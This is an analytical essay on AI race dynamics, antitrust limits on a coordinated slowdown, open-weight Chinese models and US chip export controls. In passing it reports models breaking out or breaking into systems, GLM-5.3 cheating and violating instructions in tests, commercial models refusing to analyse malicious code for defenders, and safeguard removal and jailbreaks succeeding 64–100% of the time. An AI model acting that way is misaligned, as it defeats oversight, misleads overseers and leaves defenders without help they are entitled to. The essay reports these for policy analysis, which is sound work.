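Frontier developers know a good deal about each other because they publish test scores and sell their models to anyone, including competitors' staff. *Racing to the Precipice* might suggest that this knowledge is dangerous, but Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, trace the danger to the extreme assumption that the slightest advantage in performance guarantees victory. In a real race, a developer that is slightly behind may get lucky and find a better algorithm.

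One model of a race between two developers varies its "decisiveness", meaning how much a small advantage improves the chance of winning. Developers that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close may abandon precautions to get ahead. In a highly decisive race, the second effect outweighs the first, so public information about rivals is more dangerous than private information. In less decisive races, public information is often safer.

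Emery and colleagues also model races in which the loser contributes to the danger. The risk rises as the loser's share grows, because losers tend to be weaker developers that have taken fewer safety precautions. Each developer also has less reason to invest in safety if everyone benefits from it, as with countries that leave others to cut carbon emissions. The paper doesn't test larger groups, but this problem would probably get worse with more developers. The unilateralist's curse is also more relevant when losing systems can cause disasters, because any developer could then cause one.

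### When it helps if a laggard catches up

Developers don't have to release a system as soon as they can build it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, each state can wait, use a less powerful version that it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. Using the most powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster for both states. A state that waits long enough learns to use the technology safely, unless its rival wins or causes a disaster first.

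The effect of catching up depends on what the state that is behind, the laggard, does in the meantime.

| Situation | What the laggard does while behind | What happens to the risk if it catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate enmity, or a laggard too weak to have much chance | Waits | Rises |
| High enmity and a laggard with a reasonable chance | Uses technology it barely understands | Falls |

Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. The runner most tempted to cheat is close enough to win, but only by cheating. A runner who is level with the leader can win honestly and has a lot to lose by cheating, while one who is far behind gives up. When a state in the tempted runner's position catches up, it takes less risk because it can get the same performance from technology it understands better.

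The results extend to three racers. If enmity is low, or the less advanced technology works poorly, the safest arrangement is one leader and two laggards. If enmity is high and that technology works well, a three-way tie is safest. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. Knowing that there are three developers therefore isn't enough to tell how dangerous the race is.

Making the technology safer can also make a disaster more likely. In one of the paper's examples, with low enmity, both states always use their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 per cent, neither uses it. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both states to use a version they had been avoiding, and the overall chance of a disaster would rise. Further improvements would eventually bring the total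 risk down again.

Lower enmity has no such drawback, because in this model it either reduces the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged, whoever is ahead. Improving relations is therefore a safer aim than widening or narrowing the gap between competitors, and Stafford and his co-authors make a similar point about countries outside the race. But enmity between governments is hard to reduce, and a policy to limit the number of competitors may increase it.

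### A few companies can still struggle to agree

A slowdown may fail if even one developer near the frontier refuses to join, because that developer could overtake the rest. Suppose each developer independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that they all agree is 73 per cent for three developers, 53 per cent for six and 28 per cent for twelve. This is the basic argument that small groups can bargain more easily. But if two hostile developers each have a 50 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that both agree is 25 per cent, less than half the figure for six friendly ones.

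The leading American companies are few, and they all answer to the same government. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for them to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said publicly that they agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued all four companies.

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs allege that competitors agreed to improve their products more slowly (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They say this broke section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain competition. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

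The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, including the companies' own discussion of the legal problem, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman then said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, and its policy chief confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

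Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object if a company decides on its own to slow down, or if companies ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind. The plaintiffs themselves cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

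Neither regulation nor an exemption that lets companies coordinate a slowdown is likely to come easily. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected calls for regulation. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. By calling the request "moat-digging", the administration implied that the companies were trying to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call the request a ruse, but they want talks on AI safety to go ahead under a different structure.

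In August, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson cited nearly weekly releases of new models as evidence of healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Armstrong and his co-authors would have reason to see the same releases as a warning. Both could be right, because competition can give customers better products while leaving developers less time to test them.

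AI companies may be able to discuss safety agreements legally without an antitrust exemption. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, most of the antitrust experts asked about such agreements opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. One suggestion was that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that suppress competition. Another thought the law might not let regulators weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, which would make an actual slowdown harder to approve than, say, a common test.

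The lawsuit's allegations are unproven, and the companies may win. Even so, it shows that a shared nationality can hinder an agreement as well as help it, because the courts that can enforce the agreement can also forbid it. American permission also might not be enough for companies that operate worldwide. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that they have nobody to ask for a similar waiver in Europe.

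A government can impose the same limit on every developer in its country. Such a law would remove the need for developers to agree among themselves, and it could bind twelve companies almost as easily as three. For domestic developers, then, having a common authority may matter more than having few developers. The United States and China have no such authority above them, so an agreement between them depends much more on whether each side wants it.

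### Would one project be better still?

A government could also avoid the need for a bargain by merging the developers. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging all Western projects would do more harm than good, but they are very uncertain. They also urge anyone who is confident that merging would be good to be less confident.

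A merger would remove most racing between Western companies, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. It would also remove some useful competition, which gives companies a reason to examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products if customers can recognise them. Regulation might reduce harmful racing while keeping these benefits.

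The effect on the race with China is less clear. A project with all the West's chips could move faster and gain a larger lead, which would give it more time for safety work. But bureaucracy and the loss of ideas from competing companies could slow it down. China might merge its own developers in response, try harder to steal the project's weights, or blockade Taiwan to cut off its chip supply. And a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause, even with a large lead.

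Forethought mainly objects that the project would have too much power. No Western competitor could offer a similar system, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models. Its leaders would also work closely with the US government, so two centres of power would become one. A small group could more easily keep the most capable systems for itself or train them to be secretly loyal to it. The founders could write checks and balances into the project's rules, but the project might ignore them once it was powerful enough.

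Outside criticism would suffer too, because fewer independent people would have the expertise to notice a fault or the incentive to expose it. In one small example, Anthropic discovered break-ins by its own models when it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If one project had employed both companies' staff, its managers could have kept the first incident quiet, and no competitor would have had a reason to look for others.

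A single project would also be a single point of failure. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money for security, but it would attract more determined thieves. A flaw in its training could affect every advanced Western model, and there would be no separately built system to compare them with.

The unilateralist formula gives a rough idea of how much extra carelessness would cancel out the benefit of a merger. Six developers with independent 5 per cent risks have a combined risk of 26.5 per cent, so a single project would be safer unless its own risk rose above that. If most of the developers' mistakes were shared, their combined risk would be only 9.8 per cent, and the single project would be less safe if losing critics and competitors roughly doubled its risk.

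Hadshar and Davidson, who also co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, take the danger of concentrated power seriously. They put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, and say they could be wrong about the merger if they have given too little weight to AI takeover or the spread of extremely dangerous technology. Someone who thinks AI takeover is likely could accept much of their analysis and still prefer one project, provided it would slow down.

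Some proposed compromises might preserve several centres of power. One would require a central body to approve any training run meant to produce a much more capable model. Under another, a central project would do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share its models with companies that would adapt and sell them. Both would limit the most dangerous activity without giving one organisation control of everything built on it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) discusses a joint project between governments. This might reduce hostility if rivals were willing to join, but getting them to join would itself require an international agreement.

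### Would removing Chinese developers remove the right ones?

*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay on Substack, defends American chip controls partly on the ground that they limit how many people have powerful AI, which it compares to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But the essay admits that people who want fewer controllers "cannot agree who those people should be". A Chinese researcher could accept the whole argument for having fewer developers and conclude that the American ones should stop.

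Removing many companies may also reduce risk less than their number suggests. China has dozens of developers, but most can't yet build the most dangerous systems, so shutting them out would prevent few catastrophes for now. Nationality is also an imperfect guide to how careful a developer is. A rule that removed every Chinese developer would remove Z.ai and Alibaba but leave xAI, which the Future of Life Institute scored lower on safety than either.

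The race models offer a better argument for removing Chinese developers. If the United States could keep all of them permanently out of the race, there would be fewer teams, and probably less enmity because the remaining companies would fear each other less than they fear Beijing. Some enmity would remain, because companies in the same country can also be on bad terms. Musk, for example, sued OpenAI in 2024.

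A policy that only partly worked could have the opposite effect. Chinese developers might stay close enough to win only by taking less care, which is the dangerous position in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Beijing might also give its scarce chips to one or two national champions. The number of developers would fall while enmity rose, and in Armstrong's model two bitter enemies can be more dangerous than six developers that get along. The champions would also be closer to the Chinese state, which would worry anyone who already feared how the state would use AI.

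The nuclear comparison is only partly reassuring about a contest between two powers. The United States and the Soviet Union had most of the world's nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and Stafford and colleagues note that false warnings of attack repeatedly brought the world close to nuclear war. The two governments could negotiate directly, and they eventually signed arms control treaties, but this took years. They also had reasons to want agreement other than there being only two of them.

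A leader may also have to offer its rival something. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which a laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This resembles the nuclear bargain in which countries give up the bomb and get help with peaceful nuclear power. When the prize for coming first is large, whether the two can avoid a race depends on the gap between them. A laggard that is almost level may prefer to try to win, and one that is very far behind may have little to give up that the leader would trade for.

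## What changes when Chinese developers release their models for download?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run it. Thousands of people might have their own copies of a frontier model even if only a few companies could train one. Most leading Chinese companies publish weights, so a plan to reduce danger by limiting who trains models also has to address who can download them.

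A company releases a model for download by posting its trained weights on a site such as Hugging Face. People who download them don't need an account with the company. They can train the model further, connect it to any tools and share their own version. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, has 320 billion weights. At one byte each, they would fit on a portable hard drive, but running the model at a useful speed takes a server with several AI chips.

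People who download these models get a working model without a full record of how its developer made it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, and none includes the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Many people call such models "open source" anyway, but Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for releases that include the training data and code.

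A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it can't undo the release. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor for misuse, improve safeguards on copies already in use, control who has access, or withdraw the model. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model involved. Z.ai couldn't do that with GLM-5.3, because deleting its own files would leave everyone else's copies intact.

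### How far behind are open models?

The best open-weight model is Chinese and is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on an index of general ability. By this measure, on December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

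Open models appear to lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months since January on its general index.

| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag |
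|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates disagree partly because they were made on different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag grew to 93 days only because 29 days passed without a better open model. Barry's October figure doesn't include those weights because it predates their release.

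The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer long tests. Closed models had also made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026, which may have left open models further behind in hacking than in other fields.

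Even two general indexes can give different impressions. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on one index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Raschka used a different index from the same firm because the tests behind the first one change between versions, so it is unsuitable for comparisons over time. All these figures probably understate the distance to the true frontier, since companies may have better unreleased models.

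### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Chinese open models are popular around the world. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counts more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, more than for any other family. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) concludes that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seem to have caught up with or overtaken foreign rivals in both ability and adoption. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* cites a Mozilla finding that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter serves developers who compare models from different providers, so its figures leave out most people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

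A shortage of chips is probably one reason Chinese developers release their models openly. Luong compares the largest publicly known training runs of 2025 in the United States and China. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 33 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which took about 1.5 × 10²⁵. A company without enough chips to serve the whole world can let users run its models on their own. Outside developers also improve the models and find new uses for them, and the company can learn from this work without paying for it.

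Chinese developers also release their models because Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, and because the government wants businesses to adopt AI quickly and depend less on foreign technology. Luong does not settle whether Chinese companies prefer openness or adopted it out of necessity. Stanford HAI warns that the government's support may not last and that nobody knows whether the companies can make enough money while giving their models away.

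Release policy also varies within each country. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service, while Amazon, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI have published the weights of some models. By Raschka's figures, the best open model would be only about three months less advanced if the Chinese open models didn't exist, assuming that Amazon didn't rely on Chinese work to build Ergo.

### Whose care matters after release?

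A model's safety depends mainly on its developer until release, and then also on everyone who downloads it. The history of GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a developer can lose influence over its model.

Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company then judged it so capable that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks of safety work and at first gave access only to selected security partners. In a Reuters report, Baptista and Chen describe protections including systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them.

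The screening and monitoring systems are separate from the model, so people who run their own copies can leave them out. The refusal training is part of the weights, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples. People without the skill to do this can wait for someone else to upload a version with the safeguards removed. A company can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when it adapts the model to its own business.

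Some attackers wouldn't need to alter GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private. They compared a downloadable model with a protected service, so the difference reflects the decision to release the weights as well as the care taken in training.

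A developer can provide longer-lasting protection by removing dangerous material from the training data. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist later tampering much better than models whose developers tried to make them safe after training. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. Filtering also looks more promising against biological weapons than against hacking, because a model that repairs security flaws needs much of the knowledge that an attacker would want.

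A careful developer can therefore still reduce the risk through what it teaches the model, how thoroughly it tests the model and whether it publishes the weights. Publishing the weights can undo much of the benefit of careful training and testing, whatever the developer's nationality. If Amazon published a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, criminals could remove its safeguards by the same methods.

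Releasing models for download also limits what a careful competitor can achieve by holding back. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, the partners used the head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar abilities had reached the public. Anthropic's caution was useful, but the protection it gave lasted only months. Uren (2026) had already argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models were ending any hope of keeping such abilities from attackers.

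### Attacks with cheap open models

Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Open models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

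On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

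The report supports concern about open models, but it shows that keeping weights private doesn't stop every criminal from misusing a model. The damage so far is well short of a catastrophe. The danger would be much greater if an open model gave similar help with a contagious pathogen, because people can't be protected from a pathogen in a few days, the way software can be patched.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

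In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which sets out how a developer should decide whether to release weights. It considers four dimensions of risk:

- deployment environment, meaning where people will run the model and under what oversight
- threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm, from criminals to human error to the model's own misalignment
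- enabling capability, meaning what the model could do without added safeguards
- societal resilience, meaning how well society could withstand the harm and recover.

A model is too dangerous to release when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. That judgment can change over time, since a model that would cause chaos today might be acceptable in a year if companies had fixed the flaws it could exploit.

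The framework sets stricter triggers for open models than for closed ones. A company that keeps its weights private can judge the model as customers will use it, with filters and monitoring on, but a company that plans to publish them has to judge what a skilled, well-funded team could get the model to do by retraining it. Suppose a developer scores models from 0 to 100 on how much they help with cyberattacks and won't accept a score above 60. If a model scores 45 with its safeguards on and 70 after an expert removes them, the developer could sell access to it but shouldn't publish its weights.

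Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers can publish models in the green zone. In the yellow zone they should use a staged or restricted release, for instance by letting only approved researchers download the weights. In the red zone they should suspend the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only help others defend themselves.

This is more demanding than judging a model by how it refuses requests in a test. The framework also warns that risk can add up even if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than those already available. But it gives no numerical limits, and Z.ai would have to apply it against its own commercial interests. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of careful staged release. Giving security partners early access did help defenders prepare, but the last stage was still a full release of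 a model whose safeguards Anthropic found easy to bypass.

### Does openness make loss of control more likely?

Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control out of their framework's list of risks that openness worsens. They say there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk, and they promise to add it if evidence appears. But the framework still includes "red lines" for loss of control, taken from an earlier document, so a model that crossed one should stay unpublished.

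There is a reasonable case for leaving open release out of an assessment of catastrophic risk. The best-documented breakouts of 2026 involved closed models at OpenAI and Anthropic. A superintelligence might also escape while its developer was still testing it, in which case the developer's release policy would make no difference. Open weights also help researchers study the problem. For example, the attempt to find reward-seeking in Olmo 3 relied on published versions of the model from different stages of training.

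Releasing a model for download affects at least two of the conditions that Bengio and colleagues set out for loss of control. One is the model's tendency to defy people, which users can increase by retraining it, even unintentionally. The other is opportunity. Nobody can stop a careless user from giving an open model broad permissions and leaving it unwatched. An open model also wouldn't need to steal its own weights to spread, because anyone could already download them.

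Releasing a model for download could allow more dangerous incidents because the developer can no longer monitor every run. Suppose, as an invented example, that a flaw leads a model to attempt a breakout in 100 of every million runs, and the developer's monitoring stops 95 per cent of attempts. If every run takes place on the developer's computers, 5 attempts per million runs succeed. If the developer publishes the weights and half the runs go unmonitored, more than 50 succeed. The developer could also withdraw a closed model after the first serious incident, but could not recall copies that others had downloaded.

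In tests by the security company Irregular, the open model GLM-5.3 cheated and violated instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Closed models do this too, so the tests can't show that openness made the behavior worse. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same model's behavior on its developer's service and on other people's computers, where they usually can't observe it.

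Tse and colleagues are right that the evidence is thin, but that is a poor reason to omit stricter triggers for loss of control. They set stricter triggers for misuse because developers lose control over open models, and they didn't wait for a count of the resulting attacks. The same reasoning applies to loss of control, because nobody can recall a released model, and evidence that arrived after a dangerous release would come too late to prevent it.

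### What the public gains

Open models have large benefits, some of them for safety. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hall reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Defenders can also run such a model on their own computers without sending private data to anyone. Z.ai made a similar argument for GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams should have tools as good as those a few chosen companies have.

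Outsiders can examine an open model far more thoroughly than a closed one, because they can look inside it and test it after deliberately tampering with it. This makes some of a Chinese developer's claims easier to check. But if they find a fault, it remains in copies already downloaded unless users choose to install a new version. When Anthropic fixes a safeguard on its own service, the fix can reach all its customers.

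Openness can also prevent a few companies or governments from keeping the best AI for themselves. The computer scientist Ion Stoica told Hall that he questions letting so few people control the most powerful systems. Someone who mainly fears an AI-enabled coup has good reason to agree with him, while someone who mainly fears engineered pathogens may prefer that fewer copies exist. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the strain on security teams looked like "the system working", because more people were trying to patch the internet.

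### Copying and chip controls

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, saves compute because the stronger model has already done most of the computation needed to find good answers. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1, using R1's reasoning to train smaller models that cost less to run.

Chinese companies may also have copied American models this way. Researchers suspect that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to a summary of Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. But copying is unlikely to explain all of China's progress. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes that model's success to Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and other known methods, with far fewer resources than its American rivals had.

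Distillation can spread a model's abilities without the precautions taken by the company that first developed them. A developer that trains its model only on another model's answers to programming questions can teach it to program without teaching it when to refuse. If the developer then publishes the weights, people can use an ability first developed by an American company without that company's safeguards. American companies can try to block bulk copying from their services, but anyone can distil an open model on their own computers.

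Denying chips to Chinese companies can slow the training of their next model, but it doesn't affect copies of models they have already released. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and those chips can be anywhere, including in American data centres. Luong makes the related point that open models could help China gain an advantage in factories and robots even if the controls on training succeed.

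If a shortage of chips also encourages Chinese companies to publish their models, export controls could make those models weaker but leave the companies with less control over who uses them. A government that wants to keep a dangerous model out of public hands has to prevent its release. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban could stop American companies from publishing weights, but stopping Chinese companies would require Beijing's cooperation.

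## Whom do American chip rules deny, and do they test for safety?

The United States can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, but it has a lot of control over who gets American AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, keeps a list of goods that companies need a licence to export. For advanced AI chips, whether a company needs a licence depends on where the chips are going and who will receive them. BIS reviews applications under either a "presumption of denial", which means it normally refuses, or "case-by-case review", which means it starts with no presumption.

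A seller needs a licence if the customer, or the customer's ultimate parent company, is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Johnson counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) that this requirement applies everywhere outside the United States. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company therefore counts as Chinese.

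In October 2022, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* began the present controls, with a presumption of denial for most sales of advanced chips to China. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set up licensing for most of the world and added controls on the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce this rule. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), President Trump said on December 8, 2025, that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200 chip, with a 25 per cent payment going to the United States. In January 2026, BIS changed its licensing policy to allow these sales.

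### The rule of November 2026

The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals mainly with renting chips. A company in Beijing can train a model by renting time on chips in a Malaysian data centre. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing power this way was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. Chinese companies could therefore lawfully rent chips that they couldn't lawfully buy.

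The rule restricts renting as follows:

1. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre, in any country, that gives "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or the embargoed countries. A company's ultimate parent counts here too.
2. A data centre that starts serving such customers later needs a licence at that point, even if it bought its chips for another purpose.
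3. A data centre that was already serving them must get a licence to continue, or face export restrictions in future.
4. Recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets a ceiling of 21,000 units for chips in the H200's class, so a customer would need more than 570 of them to cross the threshold. A cluster of that size is small by frontier standards, and working with 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent of full speed, it would take more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations, the amount of computing at which several national rules and proposals start to apply. Morrison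 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS counts linked data centres together, so a customer can't avoid the threshold by spreading its work over several sites that operate as one.

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. A third part gives chip designers in certain countries fewer ways to show that the chips they order from a factory are not restricted AI chips.

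| Part of the rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Licences for new chips going to data centres that serve the listed companies | From November 19, 2026 |
| Licences for the five added countries | From November 19, 2026 |
| Licences for data centres already serving the listed companies | Within 90 days, so by February 17, 2027 |
| Qualifying shipments already on their way | A conditional 30-day allowance |
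| Public comments | Until January 19, 2027 |

Johnson reports that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to get licences, but the rule itself gives the 90 days to data centres already providing the service. BIS issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public has commented, so details such as the threshold could still change.

### The official reasons

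In 2022 BIS said China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces, design nuclear weapons and missiles, and monitor its citizens without regard for their basic rights. The examples BIS gave in 2026 were weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyberattacks, theft of algorithms, and disinformation, but not surveillance of citizens.

Other official statements emphasise different goals. BIS (2026) says in its press release that the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and protecting America's lead (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China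 Was Exploiting*, 2026).

The dangers BIS listed as reasons in 2022 and 2026 all come from people using AI systems that work as intended, not from misalignment or loss of control. The 2026 text refers throughout to "Super Intelligence", but an executive order told federal agencies to use that term for AI of every kind, so its use here doesn't show concern about either.

The withdrawn 2025 rule, which BIS never enforced, came closer to a safety test. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says it offered the best models and large clusters of chips to countries and companies that accepted "certain safety and security mitigations".

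A rule can reduce a danger that its authors didn't mention. But if it worked as a safety rule, a developer's safety practices should affect which chips the developer can get.

### Three applicants

The first of three hypothetical companies is a developer in Hangzhou that tests every model for dangerous abilities, gives outside evaluators access and delays a release when they find a problem. The second is a developer in Texas that skips those tests and ignores warnings from its own monitors. The third is in Singapore and has its own management and laboratory, but a Chinese company owns it.

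| What the company wants | Careful developer in Hangzhou | Careless developer in Texas | Chinese-owned company in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| To buy the newest chips for use where it is based | Presumption of denial | No export licence needed | Presumption of denial |
| To buy H200 chips for use where it is based | Case-by-case review | No export licence needed | Presumption of denial |
| To put the newest chips in its own data centre in Malaysia | Presumption of denial | Exempt from the new requirement if the seller reports the sale | Presumption of denial |
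| To rent more than the threshold from a data centre in Malaysia | The data centre needs a licence, reviewed case by case | No licence needed because of this customer | The data centre needs a licence, reviewed case by case |

If the Hangzhou and Texas companies exchanged safety practices, every entry in the table would stay the same. The Singapore company would qualify for the exemption if an American company bought it, even with the same staff and models. Hiring more safety researchers would not improve its position.

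The Singapore company faces an even stricter rule on buying H200s than the Hangzhou company does. In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, and it kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

To sell H200 chips to China, an exporter must certify that American customers won't have to wait longer for chips, and that China will get no more than half as much of the product's computing power as American customers have received. The chips must not be for military use, and the buyer must protect them physically and screen anyone who uses them remotely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to check whether the chips are as powerful as the exporter says, but nobody has to test the models that the buyer trains on them.

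One condition does concern models. A buyer that rents out its H200s must make sure nobody passes weights trained on those chips to users the buyer hasn't disclosed, unless BIS agrees. This could slow the spread of a dangerous model, but a developer could comply without checking whether its model was safe.

Case-by-case review gives officials some discretion, so a good safety record might help a developer's application. But the published conditions for H200s don't require applicants to submit a safety record, and good safety practices don't exempt a developer from needing a licence in any of the three cases.

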